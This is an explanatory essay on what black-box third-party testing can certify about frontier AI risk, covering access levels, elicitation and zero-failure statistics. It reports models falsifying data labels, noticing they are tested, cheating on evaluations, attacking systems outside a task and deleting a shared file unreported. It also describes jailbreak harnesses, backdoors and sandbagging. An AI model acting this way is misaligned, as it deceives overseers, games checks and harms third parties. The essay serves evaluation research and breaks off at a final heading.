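# What black-box third-party testing can and cannot certify about frontier AI risk

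## What is black-box third-party testing, and what would it certify?

In black-box third-party testing, an organisation separate from an AI model's developer examines the model by sending it prompts and reading its outputs, without seeing its internal workings. The models tested are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. The testers include government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. They do much of their work shortly before a model's release, and developers often summarise the findings in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model.

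Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Apollo Research had three days of access to a near-final version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo looked for strategic deception and sabotage in six test environments. For two of those days, Apollo could also read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text a model writes before its answer. In one environment, a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 baseline runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified no labels in a further 20,000 runs where the prompts explained the harm inaccurate data would do.

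Astra's reasoning text expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Because of this and the short window, Apollo held that the low rates, including the 0.17%, were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) in either direction. It reached this view despite 30,000 runs and a two-hundredfold improvement on an earlier model.

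### Kinds of access

How much a tester can find out depends first on the access the developer gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) extends the vocabulary of software testing to AI. With black-box access, a tester can run a fixed set of harmful requests and count how many the model fulfils. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, commonly the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. A tester can use these to search for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the model's safety training. The tester changes a word in the prompt, checks whether a compliant answer has become more probable, and keeps the change if it has.

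White-box access lets a tester inspect the whole system, including the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the activations (the values it computes while processing an input) and the gradients (how the output would shift if those numbers changed slightly). The tester can also train the model further. Casper and colleagues illustrate the benefit with sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to its user's opinions. With queries alone, a tester can only collect examples in which conservative and liberal users get the same answer. If the tester can also see the activations, they can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. The classifier may just be a poor one, but its failure is evidence about more than the conversations the tester happened to try. A developer can also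 let testers run these analyses through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access.

Outside-the-box information covers how the developer trained, tested, secured and used the model. It includes data, code, records, internal results and accounts from staff. A tester with the training data can search it for material planted to corrupt the model. This information is separate from access to the model rather than a level above white-box access, because a tester with every document but no model could not run a query.

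Chain of thought is hard to place in this scheme. The model writes it just as it writes the answer, so a tester who reads it is still reading output, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list it under black-box access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. But developers often remove it before the reply reaches the tester. METR and Apollo have had reasoning traces in OpenAI evaluations since GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Even so, Apollo had none for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra's evaluation awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5. A report on a black-box test therefore needs to state whether the tester could see the chain of thought. Even a tester who can read it needs more than standard black-box access to delete the model's remarks about being tested and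 see whether its behavior changes, as Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) points out.

Researchers also disagree about how to classify fine-tuning, which means further training on new examples. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on a tester's own data as grey-box access, but Casper and colleagues group fine-tuning with white-box methods. The white-box label seems better because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, even if the tester never sees them.

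### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues also distinguish model access from information about the model and the time allowed for testing, and they combine the three into access levels.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, chain of thought, earlier checkpoints, a "helpful-only" version without harmlessness training, filters on or off | System prompt, dual-use topics in the training data, list of safety measures and how well filters perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
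| AL2 | AL1 plus output probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning on the tester's data | AL1 plus tool configurations, sampling settings and detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients and fine-tuning towards any objective | AL2 plus detailed contents of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

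AL1 is the least that Charnock and colleagues think the European Union's code of practice requires, but it is more than testers usually get. Apollo's three days with Astra fall far below it, whether or not Apollo had access to the chain of thought. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists disclosed testing windows, which an AI model compiled and miclchen spot-checked. METR had 7 days with GPT-4.5, SecureBio, a biosecurity group, had 8 with GPT-5.5, and UK AISI had 3 working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR's three weeks with GPT-5 were unusually long. Deep access does not always come with a long testing window. For GPT-5, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded access to versions without filters or harmlessness training, but no continuous window longer than three weeks.

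A day of access may also allow less than a day of testing. Testers often share a single connection and quickly reach its usage cap, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They are in a poor position to complain because companies grant access voluntarily, former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios, and "you have to stay on their good side."

A developer can make up for a shortfall in one dimension with more of another, up to a point. For example, output probabilities reduce the number of samples a tester needs for a stable estimate, which partly makes up for a shorter testing period. But extra documents are of little use to a tester who has no time to read them, and some shortfalls cannot be made up at all. Charnock and colleagues give the example of backdoors, harmful behaviours triggered by a particular input, which remain very hard to find by querying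 even when the tester has the entire training set.

### What a certificate has to state

Casper and colleagues use "audit" for any structured evaluation that aims to identify risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits from evaluations, which is more helpful here. An evaluation measures or characterises some property of a model or of the organisation that runs it. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, then states a degree of assurance. The paper grades that assurance from AAL-1 to AAL-4 (AI Assurance Levels, separate from the access levels above) and places the best current practice at AAL-1. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4, and Brundage and colleagues consider both AAL-3 and AAL-4 beyond what is technically and organisationally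 feasible today.

To certify is to state, with a given confidence and scope, that a risk lies below a stated threshold. This is more definite than an evaluation, which may end with a score, or an audit, which may end with a set of findings, because the signer commits to a claim that could turn out to be false. If the claim, threshold, confidence level or scope is missing, nobody can tell what the signer has promised.

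Apollo's figures for Astra are enough to build a small certificate claiming that the model seldom falsifies data labels. "Seldom" here means that the harm rate is below a threshold, say 3 in 1,000 runs. The harm rate is the probability that one trial, drawn and scored in a stated way, gives a harmful output. If the runs were independent, a binomial calculation from 17 failures in 10,000 runs puts the harm rate below the threshold with 99% confidence. The certificate covers one near-final checkpoint, in one simulated research task, under the baseline prompt.

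A certificate in that form would be sound, but hardly anyone would have a use for it. People want to know whether Astra deceives those it works for, across all the work they give it. Another 10,000 runs in the same environment would make the figure more precise but would not widen the certificate's scope.

Scope matters because harm rates can vary widely with the details of a test. UK AISI gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went after targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 samples (12%), for instance by trying to get malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%), so neither figure is Astra's harm rate in general. The scope is also limited in time, because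 developers keep changing models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when they no longer hold.

Thresholds also cause problems, because a developer may decide on other grounds once a model reaches them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had roughly reached the benchmark thresholds below which the company could straightforwardly rule out the next tier of risk from autonomous AI research. Anthropic still ruled it out, mainly on qualitative impressions of the model's work on long, complex tasks and a survey of its own employees. That judgement may well have been right, but an outside tester cannot certify a model against a developer's impressions.

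### Five kinds of claim

A certificate could cover a model's capabilities, its propensities, the strength of its safeguards, hidden behaviour, or the developer's practices. The model's outputs provide very different evidence about each.

A capability is something a model can do when a tester tries hard to bring it out. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, budget and retraining to do so. If a model writes a working cyberattack, that output shows it has the capability. The claim that a model *lacks* a capability is less certain, because it holds only for the elicitation that the tester managed. When UK AISI raised the budget in its simulated attacks on computer networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. OpenAI sensibly concludes that a score that is still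 rising is a lower bound on what the model can do.

Propensity is what a model tends to do of its own accord in a given situation. Astra's false labels are evidence of propensity, and so is UK AISI's test of Claude Opus 4.6, which found no instance of the model sabotaging AI safety research in three working days. UK AISI noted that this might not settle the matter, because the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, wait until it was confident of not being caught, or respond to a trigger that the test did not contain. Apollo tested the same model but declined to give any formal assessment because the model remarked so often on being evaluated. Testers can observe propensities in a model's outputs, but only in the situations they think to build, and only if the model behaves there as it would elsewhere. OpenAI's playbook explains in some detail how to support claims about capabilities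 and safeguards, but leaves propensity claims as an open problem.

Safeguards are the protections between a capability and its misuse, such as refusal training, filters and monitors. Testers can see a breach directly in the outputs. UK AISI found a single attack pattern that drew forbidden cyber content from GPT-5.5 on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, which showed that an expert could get past the safeguards. A refusal is harder to interpret. Casper and colleagues note that a tester with only black-box access cannot study the filters separately from the model, and so cannot tell which of them produced the refusal. One use of the AL1 option to switch the filters off is to tell these cases apart.

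Hidden behaviour is conduct that a model shows only under conditions the tester does not know about, or that it suppresses when it detects a test. Examples include backdoors and sandbagging, which is deliberately underperforming on a test. Hidden behaviour can in principle show up in outputs, but the tester has to find an input or setting that triggers it without knowing what that trigger is. Casper and colleagues state that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Apollo Research asks for access to activations partly because a model may internally represent that it is being tested without ever writing so, even in its chain of thought.

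A tester can learn about the developer's own practices from a model's outputs only by accident. After an earlier security incident, OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and set up monitoring that pages staff who can halt a run. A tester with unlimited queries still could not learn whether the encryption is sound or whether anyone answers the page. Brundage and colleagues add that harm can arise from a model the company uses only internally, which an outsider may have no way to query. Checking claims about security, monitoring or internal use requires records, system logs and interviews with staff.

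## What can testers establish from inputs and outputs alone?

A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs can prove that a model is dangerous, sometimes with a single output. In 2026 UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated takeover of a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The first success was enough to establish a minimum capability, and access to the model's weights would not have strengthened the proof. The capability is fairly specific, though, because the simulated networks are small and undefended, and the attacker starts with a foothold inside.

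A single failure can prove as much about safeguards, as UK AISI's attack pattern against GPT-5.5 did. According to OpenAI, the testers used its coding agent, Codex, to build a custom harness, the software that gives a model its tools and tracks its progress. The harness inserted the bypass into the conversation and kept it there across turns.

Models answer partly at random and graders make mistakes, so one transcript could be a fluke. But anyone with the same access can rerun the attack, and once it has worked several times, the developer no longer has to trust the tester's methods or motives. The tester must still be able to recognise success. That is fairly easy in cybersecurity, where an exploit either works or doesn't, and much harder for a laboratory protocol that nobody will carry out.

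### Rates and comparisons

Testers can also measure how common a behaviour is by running repeated trials. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents (models that use tools to work through a task) cheat on ordinary jobs. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

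OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Testers can conclude that these two models behave differently on these tasks without seeing inside them. Models with similar scores are harder to rank. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so testers can't be confident that it cheats less than Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 8.0%. The averages also don't show where the cheating happens. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, which would matter to a customer whose work resembled that scenario.

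Outsiders can also run black-box tests on a scale that would be hard to match with deeper access. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, trying to make them misbehave. They succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at 0.3%, roughly one message in 330 succeeds, which would hardly deter a determined attacker. Skill matters too, since only about a quarter of the participants got any model to misbehave.

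Comparing models taklittle more than a shared set of tasks, so a tester can compare models from companies that would never show each other their weights. UK AISI found that the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

### O'Neil's defence of black-box auditing

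Cathy O'Neil, who runs the algorithm-auditing company ORCAA, sharply disputed Casper and colleagues' case against black-box audits in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She addressed five of their criticisms and argued that none counted against her work.

Two of the criticisms are that a black-box auditor cannot study a system's components separately and gets little insight into how to repair it. O'Neil agrees but doesn't see this as a problem. She argues that auditors should decide whether something is going wrong and engineers should find the cause. An auditor who also did repairs would have an incentive to find problems, or to find only fixable ones. She also accepts that black-box methods for explaining a system's decisions are often unreliable, but only because she thinks explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense.

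Casper and colleagues also doubt that the auditor's verdict will be right. A system can pass a statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning is flawed, and strange inputs may trigger behaviour that an auditor relying on rules of thumb would never find. O'Neil replies that the reasoning doesn't matter as long as the system consistently passes a good battery of tests. She collects all the historical data she can get and looks at how the system treated actual people, rather than relying on rules of thumb or invented inputs.

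This is convincing for the systems O'Neil audits. She told the podcast *Auditing with data* that in her experience they are almost entirely risk scores. A typical question is whether a student-loan algorithm treats Black and white applicants fairly. Such an algorithm takes in similar facts about every applicant, and many applicants have already gone through it, so unfair treatment of a large group will show up in the averages. A scoring formula also cannot distinguish an audit from a real application.

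Little of this carries over to a frontier model before release. The public hasn't used it yet, so the tester has to invent inputs, which O'Neil avoids. People who want to misuse the model will deliberately look for strange inputs, so average use is a poor guide to the danger. The model may also detect that it is being tested, which would make consistent passes weaker evidence.

O'Neil's point about components also needs qualifying. UK AISI switched off GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block unsanctioned attacks, before testing whether the model would attempt any. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that this let the testers measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. A test of the complete product could have missed this, and its result would no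 longer hold once someone removed or evaded the filters.

O'Neil also has more than black-box access. Her historical data come from the companies, sometimes because a regulator insists, and such records are outside-the-box information. Her argument strongly supports judging a system by its results, but gives weaker support for judging it through queries alone. It does hold for frontier models where the harm is common, visible in the output and part of ordinary use, such as cheating on tasks or flattering users. After release, a developer's usage logs could give an auditor the kind of history she relies on. For rare catastrophes and concealed behaviour, Casper and colleagues make the stronger case.

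### Why a failed attempt proves less

A failed attempt shows only that the model failed with the elicitation the tester used. Testers therefore can't tell from a pass rate alone whether more engineering would get the model through more tasks, as UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a tester gets a model to do and what a capable, determined user could get it to do.

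Suppose that Mythos Preview's true chance of completing The Last Ones is 30% per attempt, and that attempts are independent. Suppose also that a cruder harness would have lowered this chance to 5%, a figure invented for this example. The table gives the probability that a tester sees no successes.

| Attempts | Cruder harness (5% per attempt) | Better harness (30% per attempt) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 70% |
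| 3 | 86% | 34% |
| 10 | 60% | 3% |
| 50 | 8% | Practically zero |

A tester who made three attempts with the better harness would have a one-in-three chance of reporting that the model failed every time. With ten attempts, the tester would almost certainly see at least one success. With the cruder harness, the same model would more often than not fail all ten.

An attacker who can keep trying cares less about the success rate than about the cost of each success, so OpenAI suggests that testers consider reporting the expected cost per successful solve. If an attempt cost $100, a success would cost about $2,000 on average with the cruder harness and $333 with the better one, both too little to deter an attack on a company's network.

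Ten attempts are still too few to estimate a success rate precisely. With three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. When UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, which on its own is weak evidence of improvement. But the newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a range no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts, and one success would have been enough to show that a model could solve it. A finding that models cannot do something may not stay true for long. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by December 2026, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult range UK AISI had built.

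A tester's tools measurably affect the results. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which preserves the details a model needs during a long task. A tester whose harness lacked compaction would have underrated the model. Larger budgets also kept raising scores in UK AISI's tests, so most negative results are best treated as provisional.

OpenAI's guidance to evaluators, published in May 2026, therefore ties the setup to the claim:

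- To support a claim about capability, testers should use the strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would have.
- To compare models, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one harness for all the models or a standard set chosen in advance.
- To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest credible attack for the kind of adversary in question. Too small a budget can make safeguards look sturdier than they are, and too large a budget can exaggerate the danger.

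The first two aims conflict. A shared harness makes a comparison fair, but it may hold back whichever model it suits least, so a leaderboard position does not measure what a model can do at its best. OpenAI asks outside testers to run its models through Codex at least once as a baseline. This advice mostly makes the tests more demanding, since stronger elicitation tends to produce more alarming results, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in the outcome.

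### Cheating and leaked answers

A successful test does not always prove that a model has the capability being tested, because the model can pass without doing what the test was designed to measure. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found examples in its old test records. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4o was supposed to disable a server by exploiting a particular known flaw. Instead, it sent random data until the server stopped responding. The automatic scorer recorded a success, although GPT-4o had not shown that it could write the exploit.

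CAISI calls this grader gaming. It uses the term solution contamination for cases where the model gets hold of the answer during the test. GPT-5, for example, looked up online walkthroughs for hacking challenges and submitted the answers. CAISI recounts in *Background* that scores fell by about 15% when the testing company Scale AI blocked access to a website that hosts many benchmarks. Answers can also leak earlier, through the training data. A black-box tester can write new questions or check whether the model already knows details of a task, but cannot search the training data for the answers.

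On most of CAISI's benchmarks, successful cheating was fairly rare. OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of 498 software tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem. But cheating can also swamp a result. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate then depended on how it scored those runs:

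| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR regarded none of the three figures as robust. Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding these runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based this conclusion on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

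Attempts at cheating are common enough that testers have to look for them in every test. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model examined tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). AISI used a language model to search the records of each run and regards the rates as lower bounds because this monitor may have missed some cases. Asking the models could not replace this search, because they did not consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought also often contained no reasoning about the cheating.

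Most of the remedies require only black-box access. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends having several AI reviewers read each transcript alongside the intended solution, adding checks the tested model doesn't know about, and failing any run that breaks the rules. CAISI also rewrote its own rules, some of which had been vague or too strict. For instance, it had never told models not to look up the answers to one set of hacking challenges. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that software can detect when a model takes one.

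Some remedies make elicitation worse. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and restricts its cyber tests to approved websites, which keeps models away from published answers. UK AISI had given its agents internet access because real attackers have the whole internet. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real systems. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing only after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. A model that fails under those restrictions might still succeed for an attacker who works without them.

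## How rare a failure can a test with no failures rule out?

A test can use strong elicitation, keep the model from cheating and still produce no harmful outputs. How much this result proves depends mainly on the number of trials and is simple to calculate.

### The rule of three

Let p be the harm rate, and suppose that a tester runs n independent trials, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. Each trial passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean run would take a lot of luck. The tester decides how much luck is too much to believe in, conventionally 5%, and finds the harm rate at which a clean run would take exactly that much:

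(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After n trials with no failures, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The 95% means that a tester who always used the rule would set the bound too low at most one time in 20. The probability that this particular model is safe also depends on what the tester knew about it beforehand.

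*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight widely used test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 items. If a model produced no harmful output in 2,100 trials, the exact bound on its failure rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/2,100) = 0.00143, or 1 in 701. At that rate, a billion comparable uses would produce about 1.4 million harmful outputs. The true number might be zero, but the test cannot rule out 1.4 million. Most items in a safety test, however, are unlike everyday requests. If only one use in 10,000 resembled them, the billion uses would include 100,000 comparable ones, and the bound would allow about 143 harmful outputs from those.

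Apollo's 20,000 runs of GPT-6 Astra without a failure give a tighter upper bound on the failure rate, about 1 in 6,700. That bound applies only to falsifying labels in one environment, under prompts that explained the harm.

The rule of three is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which works for any number of failures. The upper bound after x failures is the harm rate at which x or fewer failures would have a 5% chance of occurring. One failure in n trials raises the bound from 3.0/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. A single failure in 2,100 trials would raise the bound only from 1 in 701 to about 1 in 443, even though it would prove that the harm is possible. A developer who then patched the model's response to the failing prompt and reran the suite could not claim the 1 in 701 bound, because the patch would be aimed at the test itself.

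The bound also applies only to the settings used. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to one prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

### Kaur's boundary

Any clean test gives some upper bound, but the bound may be too weak to affect a decision. Kaur therefore asks how far a clean result should shift someone's belief between two hypotheses. Under one, the harm rate is at an elevated level, p_u. Under the other, it is at a lower, acceptable level, p_s. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a clean result would be under each:

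Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

The new odds of elevated risk are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ. Kaur mostly sets p_s at half of p_u, since a 50% reduction is the improvement safety reports most often claim.

A test of a given size with no failures provides weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. AdvBench, a common set of adversarial prompts, has 520 items. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a run with no failures gives a likelihood ratio Λ of 0.073, which lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7% for someone who began with even odds. If the rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, Λ is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%.

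To find the sample size, the tester sets a target τ for Λ and solves for n:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / (p_u − p_s)

The target depends on what is at stake. A regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as costly as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, needs τ = 0.01. Recalculating from the exact formula confirms Kaur's figures:

| Elevated harm rate | Clean trials needed to halve the odds | To cut the odds tenfold | To cut the odds a hundredfold |
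|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur assumes that a tester can run at most 100,000 independent trials. A test of that size with no failures can halve the odds that a system has an elevated harm rate only if that rate is at least 1.4 in 100,000. For lower rates, Kaur argues, people should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

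The argument is sound, but the boundary depends on the standard of evidence and the testing budget. For the regulator who wants a hundredfold shift, it is about 1 in 11,000. A ceiling of 100,000 attempts also looks low for cheap prompts, since Gray Swan's contest drew 5.7 million messages, though many of those probably built on earlier ones and so were not independent. For long agent tasks, the ceiling is far too high. If a model failed all ten attempts at a simulated network attack such as The Last Ones, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

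Kaur's audit compares the eight suites by size alone. The table shows what a clean run on five of them could prove.

| Suite | Items | 95% upper bound after a clean run | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1 in 84 | 78% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 1 in 105 | 73% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1 in 134 | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 1 in 174 | 59% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 1 in 701 | 12% |

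XSTest checks whether models refuse safe requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. Neither measures harm, so their rows show only what a harm test of the same size could rule out. If no trial fails, seven of the eight suites are large enough to rule out a 1% harm rate with 95% confidence. None is large enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, which takes 2,995 trials without a failure.

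Comparing two models takes even more data. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With a suite the size of HarmBench, the chance would be 19%.

Kaur claims that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single failure, and correctly calculates that it carries 1.4 times as much evidence at a 1% harm rate and 520 prompts. But both results count in the model's favour. About five failures would be expected in 520 prompts at the elevated rate and between two and three at the acceptable rate, so a single failure also favours the acceptable rate, as Kaur acknowledges. The claim therefore does not mean that a clean run could outweigh proof of a dangerous capability.

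### Sharper tests instead of larger ones

The same formula shows how a tester can learn more from fewer trials. Instead of harm rates for single prompts, the tester can use the chance that a whole testing procedure draws out harm from an unsafe model and the chance that it draws out harm from an acceptable one. The tester learns more from each trial when the gap between these two chances is wider.

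Suppose that a team of skilled attackers breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break a model, Λ is 0.1/0.9, and the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A benchmark used to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds as much. Now suppose that the team still breaks 90% of unsafe models but also breaks 85% of acceptable ones. Attacks that work on nearly everything do little to distinguish unsafe models from acceptable ones, so five failed campaigns by this team would cut the odds only 7.6-fold, less than one failed campaign by the first team.

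Kaur chose these percentages as illustrations, and real ones are hard to measure. To measure the first, the tester needs a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says developers often build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. An outside tester would usually have to ask the developer for one, such as a version without harmlessness training. Measuring how often the procedure breaks acceptable models is harder, because someone first has to establish that a model is acceptable.

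Testers also have to count a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 prompts, each adapted to the last reply. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed.

### What aircraft software taught engineers

Engineers ran into the same limit decades ago. The usual requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what testing could do to show that software met this requirement.

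They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failing will last another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). The chance of its lasting as long again is therefore 50%. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, engineers would first have to watch a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. (The same arithmetic applies to failure-free driving miles.)

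*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy as a black box would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

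Language models are easier to test in this respect, because a prompt takes seconds and testers can run thousands at once. By Butler and Finelli's figures, if a system received one input a month and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, the wait would shrink to 16 days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests feasible. But they warned that confidence would then depend on whether the test harness and the method of judging outputs could be trusted. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing, so Kaur's 1.4 in 100,000 isn't a fixed limit either.

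### What prior evidence can add

A tester who already has good reason to think a system safe needs less evidence from the test. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how confident an observer must be beforehand to give a program an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, after a failure-free test of only a thousand hours. In two of their examples, the observer had to put that chance at 45.8% and 49.9% before the test began. They concluded that the observer must have believed from the start that the system could run that long.

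That is slightly too strong. By their own formula, an observer whose beliefs were spread over many orders of magnitude could go from 25% to 50%. But even this observer would need a reason for starting with considerable faith in the program.

A developer's track record is one possible reason for confidence, but that confidence builds slowly. If an observer initially knows nothing about a method's success rate and then sees it succeed in n projects out of n, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh project still has a 1-in-12 chance of falling short, even assuming it resembles the earlier ones. Mathematical proofs can provide stronger assurance, but they apply to a formal description of the software, and that description may not match the real world.

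For ordinary programs, reading the code can save much testing. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, describe a safety monitor that can fail only on inputs of 50 or more. A solver proves that all smaller inputs, 99.43% of the total, are safe. The tester then samples only from the rest, where each run is 176 times as informative. In their experiments, combining proof and sampling cut the number of runs by up to two orders of magnitude. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, argue that such proof methods do not scale to modern language models, which leaves black-box statistics as the strongest guarantee available.

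For an AI model, then, most of the prior evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as training data or internal test results. Suppose such records justified odds of 1,000 to 1 against an elevated harm rate, and a clean test then halved the risk. The odds would rise to about 2,000 to 1, but nearly all of the assurance would come from the records, so an auditor would need to check them at least as carefully as the test.

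Engineers can also avoid relying on such claims. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

### What breaks the formula

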